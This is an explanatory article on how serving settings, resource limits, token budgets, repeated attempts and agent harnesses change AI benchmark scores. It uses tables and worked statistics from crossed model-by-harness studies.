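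Storing a model in fewer bits does not always lower its average score. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) compared a 4-bit version of a 27-billion-parameter model with the original on 31,275 questions, and the number of correct answers changed by only six. But 436 answers went from right to wrong, and nearly as many went the other way. Someone who relies on the model for particular decisions would notice these changes, even though they nearly cancel out in the benchmark score. Some answers also changed when the researchers merely restarted the serving software.

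Long answers may explain why quantization did more harm in *Token Arena*, since a small deviation early in a long calculation can affect everything after it. Moonshot AI uses AIME for this reason in a public test for companies that serve its Kimi models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces the test to complaints from users who kept getting strange benchmark scores. Many had used the wrong decoding settings, such as the temperature, but Moonshot then also found widespread differences between its own API and those of other companies. The test first checks the settings, then runs benchmarks with published reference scores, such as 98.4% on AIME 2025 for Kimi K2.6. This takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. An evaluator can do the same with any open model by reproducing a known score through the chosen provider before measuring anything new.

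### When the API drops the reasoning

The largest API effect that Epoch AI mentions is a 23-point difference reported by MiniMax. Epoch AI describes it as a gap between MiniMax's own API and the widely used Chat Completions format. MiniMax (2025) made a slightly different comparison, between keeping the model's earlier reasoning and discarding it. Its model M2 reasons between tool calls and works best when each new request includes that reasoning, which the Chat Completions format had no way to send back.

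| Benchmark | Earlier reasoning kept | Discarded | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² (conversations with a simulated customer) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug repair) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

Bug repair may have suffered least because the agent can reread its edits and test results in the repository, while a plan for handling a customer exists only in the reasoning. MiniMax has a commercial interest in this finding, since the same post recommends its official API. But the effect is consistent with what OpenAI saw when reasoning was deleted in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

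Switching to an API that accepts the model's reasoning fixes the problem only if the harness also sends that reasoning back. MiniMax has since added a separate reasoning field to its version of the OpenAI format, and Anthropic's format could already carry reasoning, but many applications never return it. If an evaluator reports only "MiniMax-M2, Tau², 64", readers can't tell whether the API and the harness preserved the reasoning.

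### Memory and processing power

An agent's commands run in a container with its own share of memory and processing power. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount for each task. When Anthropic ran the benchmark on its own cluster, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors mostly unrelated to the model. Anthropic's system treated the recommended amount as a hard limit and killed any container that exceeded it, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allows short peaks.

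Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports the experiment that followed. The company ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks in six set-ups, which ranged from strictly enforcing the recommended resource amounts to setting no limit.

| Resources allowed | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | (baseline) |
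| Three times that amount | 2.1% | About +2 points, within the noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Extra memory, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes. It barely raised the score because most of the runs that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6. Even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded, more than 2 points of the gain would remain unexplained. Anthropic attributes the remainder to approaches that only work with plenty of memory.

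In one task, AI models must fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some begin by installing several large data-science libraries. If the memory limit is tight, the container runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any code for the task. Others write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library and need far less memory. With strict limits, the task also tests whether a model can work with little memory, so a model can fail it without making any statistical mistake.

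Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify, for each task, the resources guaranteed to the container and a higher limit at which the system kills it. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the developers have documented and matched their set-ups, because moderate differences in resources moved the score by almost 2 points, on top of 1 or 2 points of ordinary sampling error.

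The 3-point rule is only a rough guide, because the two extreme set-ups were 6 points apart. Even a 4-point lead isn't safe if nobody knows how the two systems ran. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each, because fixing a bug usually takes less memory. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

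### Time limits and crashed runs

Most agent benchmarks also limit the time per task, and any time the agent spends waiting counts towards the limit. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that slow API responses and retries left agents less time to solve problems on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Running several tasks at once also slowed the agents, because the tasks shared one internet connection and nearly all of them had to download software. When the researchers removed the time and memory limits, scores rose by 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks that had kept timing out, such as training a text classifier.

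A time limit makes a score depend on the provider's speed. In *Token Arena*, the slowest service for gpt-oss-120B produced 248 tokens per second and the fastest 2,988. An agent that writes 500,000 tokens would spend about 34 minutes generating them on the slowest service and less than three on the fastest.

Evaluators also have to decide how to score runs that crash. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of Terminal-Bench results, excluded infrastructure failures, which made up about 27% of all trials. This choice can matter more than any setting discussed so far. If a system passes 60% of the trials that didn't crash, its score is 60% when crashes are excluded and 0.73 × 60% ≈ 44% when they count as failures. Excluding crashes is fair if they happen at random, but if resource-intensive, difficult tasks crash more often, the remaining tasks are easier than the benchmark as a whole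 and the score is too high. Li and colleagues avoided much of this problem by rerunning the affected tasks.

An agent that times out, unlike one that crashes, may already have finished the work. In the same analysis, graders checked whatever the timed-out agents had left behind, and 11.8% of those runs passed. Timeouts were the most common outcome among the weakest agents, ahead of wrong answers, so these agents' low scores don't show how they would have done with more time.

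### Token budgets

A token limit doesn't depend on the provider's speed, but someone still has to choose it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raised the limit in a cybersecurity evaluation from 10 million to 100 million tokens. According to OpenAI, this improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the 59% is relative or in percentage points. A system that started at 30% would reach about 48% if the gain is relative, or 89% if it is in percentage points.

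AISI researchers have since measured such curves on more benchmarks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. All six ran in the same simple harness, which used compaction and let the model submit up to 999 answers. The last column of the table shows the average gain per tenfold increase between the two budgets.

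| Benchmark | Typical budget in tokens | Largest budget | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

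Terminal-Bench scores appear to have risen very little, but the benchmark's typical budget was already close to the largest one tested. Between those two budgets, scores climbed about as steeply as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving when the tokens ran out. HealthBench scores, in contrast, did level off, since more than 600 times the usual budget made hardly any difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, but a model giving medical advice has no such check.

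The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because it comes from only 12 problems and the gains varied greatly between models. The scoring rule also favours large budgets, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. In half the runs, the software told the model after each submission whether it was right, which someone asking a model an expert question can seldom do. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing resubmission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it.

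Larger token budgets also lengthen a model's estimated time horizon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the leading models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, at 80% reliability, was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Tasks that take a person a minute need thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks need millions, and week-long tasks need billions. A fixed limit therefore rules out the longest tasks first, and those determine the time horizon.

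Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so progress appears faster at the larger budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper. AISI has kept the 2.5-million-token limit for some of its time-horizon estimates because, without it, the models solve too many of the available tasks for a horizon to be calculated. The limit keeps models comparable but understates what all of them can do.

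Very small token limits can change which model ranks first. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four fairly small open models with limits of 64 to 4,096 tokens per answer. On grade-school mathematics, LLaMA-3.3 70B led gpt-oss-20B by 62.4% to 48.6% with 256 tokens, but gpt-oss-20B came first with 4,096, at 94.9%. Much of this change comes from answers that were cut off at the limit. Qwen-3 32B reasons at such length that 59.7% of its answers on GPQA-Diamond were cut off even at the largest limit. On harder mathematics, gpt-oss-20B scored highest overall, but Qwen-3 scored highest on the problems that all four models finished.

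They also report that models sometimes went from a correct answer to a wrong one when the limit rose, on 3% to 19% of questions even after excluding cut-off answers, and they attribute this to overthinking. Their set-up makes that explanation doubtful. The software always picked the most probable next token, so the model should have written the same text at every limit, and a higher limit should only have prevented cut-offs. Unless the prompt stated the limit, changes in finished answers more likely came from small variations in serving, like the changes after a restart in the quantization study.

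### Several attempts at one task

An evaluator can also spend a budget on separate attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the standard way to estimate it. Generate $n$ attempts at a task, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ successes, and calculate

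$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Pass@$k$ is estimated as one minus the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no success. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task and two succeed. There are $\binom{10}{3} = 120$ ways to choose three of the ten, and $\binom{8}{3} = 56$ of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120 ≈ 0.533. For a whole benchmark, the evaluator calculates pass@$k$ for each task and averages the results.

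Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate into the earlier formula, $1-(1-p)^k$, gives a biased estimate that is too low on average. Here, the observed rate of 0.2 gives 0.488. The bias arises because the curve flattens as $p$ rises, so an unlucky sample lowers the estimate by more than an equally lucky sample raises it.

Both formulas assume independent attempts, which is false if an agent can read its notes from the first attempt during the second. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a cruder misuse, in which evaluators set $n$ to the number of test cases that one program has to pass. That calculation does not estimate what a second attempt would achieve.

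Chen and colleagues also measured how much the gain from repeated attempts depends on recognising a successful one. Their early programming model solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. When the researchers gave it 100 attempts per problem and used the benchmark's own tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. When they instead chose the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%, a gain of about 7 percentage points instead of about 40.

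The two kinds of score can differ widely. In a recent case from Zhang and colleagues, MiniMax M3, a later model from the same company, made four attempts at each of 45 SWE-bench tasks in the OpenCode harness. It solved 37 of the 45 tasks at least once, for a best-of-4 score of 82.2%, while 113 of its 180 attempts succeeded, for a mean-of-4 score of 62.8%.

If the model had had the same 62.8% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved about 98% of them within four attempts. The actual figure is much lower because the tasks differ in difficulty. The model failed eight tasks on all four attempts and solved the other 37 about three times out of four. More attempts would make success on those 37 nearly certain but might not help with the other eight.

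A system's best-of-4 score can never be lower than its mean-of-4, so comparing one system's best-of-4 with another's mean is unfair. On the same tasks, GPT-5.5 in Codex had a mean of 65.6%, slightly above MiniMax M3's, and a best-of-4 of 86.7%, against MiniMax M3's 82.2%. Comparing GPT-5.5's mean with MiniMax M3's best-of-4 would wrongly put MiniMax M3 ahead.

When the total number of tokens is fixed, more attempts leave fewer tokens for each one. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the tokens raised the solve rate from 41.7% to 60.6%. On the two programming benchmarks and FrontierMath, where an agent must build up its work over many steps, the gain was only 3 to 6 points. For the three newest models in the FrontierMath test, ten short runs did worse than one long run, so a pass@10 score is not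 always higher than a single-run score with the same token total.

### Cost per solved task

Scores at different budgets are easier to compare after dividing the average cost of a task by the share of tasks solved. Li and colleagues report both figures for Terminal-Bench 4:

| Model and harness | Cost per task | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in PI | \$4.66 | 60.3% | \$7.73 |
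| GPT-6 Astra in DeepSeek Harness | \$19.94 | 52.4% | \$38.07 |
| Claude Opus 5 in PI | \$20.28 | 30.2% | \$67.24 |

GPT-6 Astra's scores in DeepSeek Harness and PI are 8 points apart, but each solved task cost about five times as much in DeepSeek Harness. The model made 11,879 calls there, compared with 2,560 in PI, and processed six times as much new input. These costs include any extra model calls the harness made, but not grading. They also cover only the last run of each task, so they leave out runs that crashed and had to be restarted. A company would also have to pay for the machines and for people to check the work.

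GPT-6 Astra failed 25 of the 63 tasks in PI, and these figures give no reason to think that spending another \$7.73 would solve one of them. The cost per solved task is the typical cost of a success among the tasks the system could do. Even a bad system can look good on this measure. A system that costs 10 cents per task and solves only the easiest 5% costs \$2 per solved task, but it is useless for the other 95%.

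The cost of a correct answer also depends on which company serves the model. In *Token Arena*, it ranged from 0.6 to 3 cents for gpt-oss-120B.

A few runs can also account for most of an evaluation's token use. When Zhang and colleagues ran the small model Qwen3.6 in the harness Pi on SWE-bench tasks, the 5% of runs that used the most tokens accounted for about 83% of the total, and nearly all the tokens went to failed attempts. A token limit per run could have greatly reduced the number of tokens used per solved task without lowering the score much.

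## Separating the model's contribution from the harness's

Kimi K2.7 scored 70 on ClawMark in one harness and 12 in another. An experimenter has to run other models in both harnesses to tell whether the second one is poor in general or only works badly with Kimi.

### The crossed experiment

In a crossed experiment, every model runs in every harness on the same tasks. The results form a grid with a row for each model and a column for each harness. Averaging each row gives a model's score across all the harnesses, and averaging each column gives a harness's score across all the models.

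A model's main effect is the difference between its row average and the average of the whole grid. A harness's main effect is the same difference for its column. If nothing else mattered, adding the two main effects to the overall average would give every score in the grid exactly. The interaction effect is the amount by which this sum misses the score of a particular pairing. In symbols, the score of model $m$ in harness $h$ is

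$$s_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_h$ are the main effects of the model and the harness, and $\gamma_{mh}$ is the interaction effect.

If every interaction effect $\gamma_{mh}$ is zero, one model leads another by the same margin in every harness, so a test in any one of them ranks the models correctly. If the interaction effects are large, the ranking can change with the harness. The main effects also depend on which models and harnesses are in the grid. For example, adding a harness that works poorly with a model lowers that model's average, even though its weights are the same.

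### Two models in two harnesses

Li and colleagues ran a crossed experiment on models and harnesses. The table covers two of each and shows how many of the 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks each pairing solved.

| | OpenHands | PI | Both harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 (57.1%) | 19 (30.2%) | 55 of 126 (43.7%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 (49.2%) | 38 (60.3%) | 69 of 126 (54.8%) |
| Both models | 67 of 126 (53.2%) | 57 of 126 (45.2%) | 124 of 252 (49.2%) |

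GPT solved 14 more tasks than Claude out of 126, an average lead of 11.1 percentage points. The models solved 10 more tasks in OpenHands than in PI, an average lead of 7.9 points. Someone who saw only these averages would choose GPT with OpenHands, but that pairing ranked third of the four.

The averages are misleading because the harness had opposite effects on the two models. Moving from OpenHands to PI lowered Claude's score by 27 points and raised GPT's by 11. Claude leads by 7.9 points in OpenHands and trails by 30.2 in PI, a change of 38.1 points in the gap. Based on the main effects alone, Claude would solve 43.7 + 53.2 − 49.2 ≈ 47.6% of the tasks in OpenHands. It solved 57.1%, so the interaction effect is +9.5 points. In a two-by-two grid, all four interaction effects have the same size, a quarter of the change in the gap.

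With only 63 tasks, some of these differences could be luck. A rough standard error for the difference between two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{63} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{63}}.$$

All four pairings contribute a term to the change in the gap. A difference of less than about two standard errors is usually treated as noise.

| Quantity | Estimate in points | Standard error | Ratio |
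|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's lead in OpenHands | 7.9 | 8.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT's lead in PI | 30.2 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Change in the gap between harnesses | 38.1 | 12.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT's average lead | 11.1 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| OpenHands' average lead | 7.9 | 6.1 | 1.3 |

Claude's lead in OpenHands is within the noise, so the data don't establish that the ranking reverses. They do support a large lead for GPT in PI and a large change in the gap between the models from one harness to the other. Neither main effect is clearly different from zero. The formula treats the four sets of results as independent, but they all come from the same tasks. A task that is hard in one pairing is usually hard in the others, so the true errors are probably somewhat smaller than the formula gives.

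This grid is also the most extreme of many. Five models and four harnesses give 60 two-by-two grids per benchmark, and the most extreme of them will look impressive partly by chance. On the study's other two benchmarks, moving from OpenHands to PI also shifted the gap in GPT's favour, by 11.4 and 7.5 points. The direction therefore seems real, but a repeat would probably show a shift smaller than 38 points.

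### All 66 configurations

The full study has 60 configurations from five models, four harnesses and three benchmarks. Li and colleagues added Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex on each benchmark, for a total of 66. Besides Terminal-Bench 4, they used TUA-Bench, with 120 tasks of general computer use through a terminal, and ALE-CLI, with 99 tasks from professional work. Averaging their scores over the rows and columns of each grid gives these ranges:

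| Benchmark | Best minus worst model average | Best minus worst harness average | Largest harness gap for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | 7.1 | 6.4 | 13.9 (Kimi K3) |
| ALE-CLI | 8.6 | 8.2 | 15.8 (Kimi K3) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 47.2 | 6.7 | 27.0 (Claude Opus 5) |

With the same models and harnesses, the choice of harness matters about as much as the choice of model on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI. On Terminal-Bench 4, the model matters seven times as much as the harness on average, because DeepSeek V4 Pro solves about 7% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 54%. Whether the harness matters more than the model therefore depends on the tasks. The last column shows how much a single model can differ from these averages.

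Kimi K3 is the only model that scored highest in the same harness, openJiuwen, on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points over the next best harness. openJiuwen still leads on each benchmark when the three tasks that favoured it most are removed, so a few lucky tasks don't explain the advantage. The advantage varies with the subject, though. On ALE-CLI, openJiuwen beat PI by 25 points on life-science tasks but trailed it slightly on computing and mathematics.

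The developers' own harnesses did not reliably come first. Claude Code was Claude's best harness on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but OpenHands beat it by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex was never GPT's best harness and trailed the leader by 2.2 to 4.8 points. The comparison is slightly unfair to the developers' harnesses because each is measured against the best of four alternatives, and the highest of four noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. On Terminal-Bench 4, Codex trailed by three tasks and Claude Code by five. The results give no reason to think the developers' harnesses are worse, but any advantage they have is too small or too uneven to assume.

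The harnesses also differed in ways that have little to do with their design. Li and colleagues assembled the openJiuwen agent themselves from a framework, and on two benchmarks they added a notice of the remaining time before each model call. The notice may account for some of openJiuwen's lead on those two.

### Four harnesses, four attempts each

Li and colleagues counted only one run per task. Zhang and colleagues repeated every task four times, so luck is a less likely explanation for their results. Zhang's team tested each of four harnesses with each of four models on four benchmarks, and with each of three models on two more. They analysed 52,168 runs, including native pairings and stress tests. The table shows the average share of tasks solved on 45 SWE-bench tasks and on LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 tasks that require planning over a long context.

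| Model | Benchmark | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | SWE-bench | 31.1% | 32.2% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | SWE-bench | 31.1% | 62.8% | 52.2% | 30.6% |
| Kimi K2.7 | SWE-bench | 15.6% | 48.9% | 42.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | SWE-bench | 15.0% | 22.2% | 25.0% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | LOCA-Bench | 20.7% | 31.0% | 29.0% | 50.7% |
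| MiniMax M3 | LOCA-Bench | 24.0% | 21.0% | 12.7% | 87.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 | LOCA-Bench | 8.3% | 27.7% | 34.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | LOCA-Bench | 8.7% | 21.0% | 15.0% | 36.3% |

Most of the variation in the SWE-bench results comes from the interaction between model and harness. DeepSeek leads MiniMax by 5.6 points in Codex and trails it by 30.6 in OpenCode. DeepSeek's score hardly changes with the harness, while Kimi's varies by 38 points. Codex is the best harness for DeepSeek and Qwen and the worst for MiniMax and Kimi.

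On LOCA-Bench, by contrast, every model does far better in Codex than in any other harness, so Codex has a large main effect. It still helps some models more than others. MiniMax scores 63 points higher in Codex than in its next best harness, while Qwen scores 15 points higher. In Codex, MiniMax even outscores GPT-5.5, which comes from Codex's own developer and solved 76.0% of the tasks. Testing MiniMax only in the other three harnesses would have put its success rate on these tasks at 24% or less.

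Zhang and colleagues calculated interaction effects for how often runs ended normally with a gradable result, not for task scores, so these figures describe reliability more than problem-solving. Kimi in Codex came out 17.6 points below the additive prediction on SWE-bench and 14.4 above it on LOCA-Bench, but its average interaction over all six benchmarks was +0.1. An average near zero can therefore mean either that a pairing is close to the additive prediction on every benchmark or that it is far above it on some benchmarks and far below it on others.

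A developer who needs one harness for several models can still learn something from the averages. Zhang and colleagues scored each harness against the best harness for each model, and OpenCode came first. It stayed first when they left out any single model or benchmark, although the order of the other three changed.

### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

Starace predicted that a strong model can manage with almost any harness, while a weak one needs help. Starace published this prediction and the planned analysis before collecting data, so the hypothesis could not be adjusted to fit the results.

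The experiment tested five models in each of three harnesses on 139 GAIA questions at two levels of difficulty, with three attempts at each question. One harness was the simple ReAct loop. Another had separate roles for planning, acting and rating progress. The third had the model write a full plan before it could use any tools. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst harness.

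| Model | Gap on Level 1 (easier) | Gap on Level 2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

On the easier questions, the three Claude models followed the prediction, with the smallest gap for the strongest model. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap, answering 56% correctly with ReAct and 84% with the three-role harness. A statistical test clearly rejected the hypothesis that the harness has the same effect on every model. On Level 2, the three-role harness beat ReAct by 19 to 28 points for the Claude models, but its advantage for Gemini and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance.

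Opus's 28-point gap may be exaggerated. A fault in the connection to Anthropic's service ended many of the Claude runs early, and the table leaves those runs out. The fault occurred when the model fetched web pages, and questions that need web pages may be harder than average. Counting the excluded runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points.

The harnesses also had different tools, so the gap may have more to do with tools than with planning. ReAct had an interactive web browser, while the two planning harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. Opus gained almost equally from both planning harnesses. Starace also departed from the published plan by switching off the models' private reasoning to save money. A harness that makes the model write a plan may help more when the model can't reason beforehand. The failed prediction still shows that evaluators can't assume the harness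 will stop mattering as models improve.

### HAL and the CORE-Bench surprise

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), based at Princeton, tests many models on many agent benchmarks. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Sayash Kapoor of the HAL team explains that HAL was motivated partly by the lack of head-to-head comparisons between models in the same harness. HAL usually runs a model in both a harness built for the benchmark and its own general-purpose harness, the HAL Generalist Agent, in which the model acts only by writing Python code.

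CORE-Bench asks an agent to reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from its code and data. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% on the hard version in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own harness, and 33.3% in the generalist harness, according to HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. Within about a week, the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the same model in Claude Code and got a much higher score. HAL's *Claude Code* page now lists the model at 77.8% in that harness.

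HAL's organisers checked the runs for three days and corrected a few grading errors by hand, which widened Claude Code's lead. They then declared the benchmark solved, as their page *CORE-Bench Hard* records. Kapoor's announcement, which HAL reproduces under *Insights*, is dated 3 December 2025. The model was the same in both results, but a reader who saw only the first would have thought that more than half of this work was beyond Opus 4.5.

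Some other models benefited less. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% in Claude Code, below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at 46.7%. Only four models, all from Anthropic, have CORE-Bench results in Claude Code, so HAL has no data on whether the harness would have helped a competitor's model.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects more examples from HAL. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the specialised harness SWE-agent and 34% in HAL's generalist harness. GPT-5 scored 46% in SWE-agent and 12% in the generalist harness. These are among the largest harness effects on record, and both come from comparisons with the same generalist harness.

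### A regression on the HAL data

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues at MIT used HAL results for 18 models to estimate whether models or harnesses explain more of the differences in score. They first predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the cost of the run, which explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the harness improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

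This result is weaker than it sounds. Most of the harnesses in HAL serve a single benchmark, while the models appear on many. A harness term can therefore fit the peculiarities of one benchmark, but each model gets a single term that has to fit all of its benchmarks. The regression also holds cost constant, and more capable models usually cost more per token, so the cost term absorbs some of the model's contribution. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge the overlap between harnesses and benchmarks, and add that many of their results depend on using HAL's generalist harness as the baseline.

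Their comparison of rankings is more informative because they made it separately for each benchmark. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is +1 if the models rank in the same order under both harnesses, −1 if the orders are opposite, and 0 if they are unrelated. On GAIA, $\tau$ was 0.17. The chance that two randomly chosen models keep their order is $(1+\tau)/2$, or about 58%, not much above the 50% expected by chance. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the models ranked in largely the same order under both harnesses.

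The harness had a clear main effect on ScienceAgentBench. The models were more accurate and cost less to run with a harness that has them debug their own programs than with the generalist harness. On GAIA, by contrast, switching to a specialised harness improved some models and made others worse.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers were comparing harness gains with model gains before today's agents existed. Davidson and colleagues (2023) expressed the value of prompting, tools and other improvements after training as a compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the training computation to get the same improvement without the technique. If $S_0(C)$ is the score of a model trained with computation $C$, and $S_1(C)$ is the score of the same model with the technique, the gain $g$ satisfies

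$$S_1(C) = S_0(g \cdot C).$$

According to Gundlach and colleagues' summary of the results, some techniques improved performance as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in training computation would. The improvement from LATS, an early agent harness, was equivalent to about a 10-fold increase.

The measure puts models and harnesses on one scale, but a single value of $g$ for a harness assumes that it helps every model equally. In the SWE-bench results above, moving from Codex to OpenCode would give a very large $g$ for Kimi and a value below 1 for Qwen. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar conversion for cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year. In the most extreme cases in HAL, changing the harness gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price, which equals roughly two years of progress.

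### Evidence that the harness matters little

Other experiments found small differences or none. METR normally measures time horizons in two harnesses of its own, a simple ReAct loop and Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and picks the one its raters score highest. In February 2026, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on its task suite to test whether its own harnesses understated the models' capability.

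Neither native harness gave a significant improvement. METR randomly resampled its results many times and recalculated the time horizon each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, about a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse. Quadrupling Opus's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed its result in Claude Code. METR had also seen no major improvement in earlier tests with other models.

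These native harnesses are designed for a user who checks in on the agent's work, but METR's tasks have no such user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more if the user wanted. METR thinks that small changes, such as a prompt against giving up early, could moderately improve the native harnesses. METR also compared each native harness with whichever of its own two harnesses seemed to suit the model better. The test therefore shows that METR's usual measurements were not far too low, but it doesn't rule out a modest advantage for Claude Code or Codex.

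*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Most of the instructions were kept the same, and each run had a 15-minute limit.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved | MiniMax M2.5, solved | Tokens per solved task (Qwen) | Tokens per solved task (MiniMax) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
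| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

The success rates differ by at most 8 points for one model (95% confidence interval 0 to 18), while the reported token use differs by a factor of about 40. If the figures are right, a team could choose among these harnesses almost entirely by cost.

The factor of 40 is doubtful. Goose's total is about 13,000 tokens per task over some 18 turns, or roughly 700 tokens a turn. A harness that sends the whole conversation to the model each turn should need far more, since the instructions and tool descriptions alone often run to thousands of tokens. Goose probably counts its tokens differently, and Vats and Golev list differences in accounting as a possible cause. Their figures for OpenHands and OpenCode, which come from the same kind of record as each other, differ by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

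### Comparing a new harness with a second run

Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) provides the best evidence for small effects, because they measured how much scores vary when the same run is repeated. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line, and then repeated many of the runs.

On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run typically changed the outcome on 13% of the tasks. Changing the harness also changed the outcome on 13%, while changing the model changed it on 26%. Each of the three harnesses came first for some of the seven models, and none was reliably ahead on average across all of them.

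On 445 other tasks from the same benchmark, scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent, but the extra text made no measurable difference to the average score.

Two model-harness pairings did stand out. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other harnesses, apparently because OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue an answer that reached the length limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks, and OpenCode led in both runs, but the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. A harness effect therefore may not carry over even to other tasks from the same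 benchmark.

A single run can also lead researchers to report a harness effect that doesn't exist. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference.

### Why the studies disagree

Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench by 36 points over CORE-Agent, but made no measurable difference to the same model in METR's test. Much of this discrepancy comes from the harnesses Claude Code was compared with. METR had worked on its own harnesses for a long time, while CORE-Agent evidently limited Opus 4.5's performance. A large gain can come from a good new harness or a bad old one, and the difference between two scores doesn't show which.

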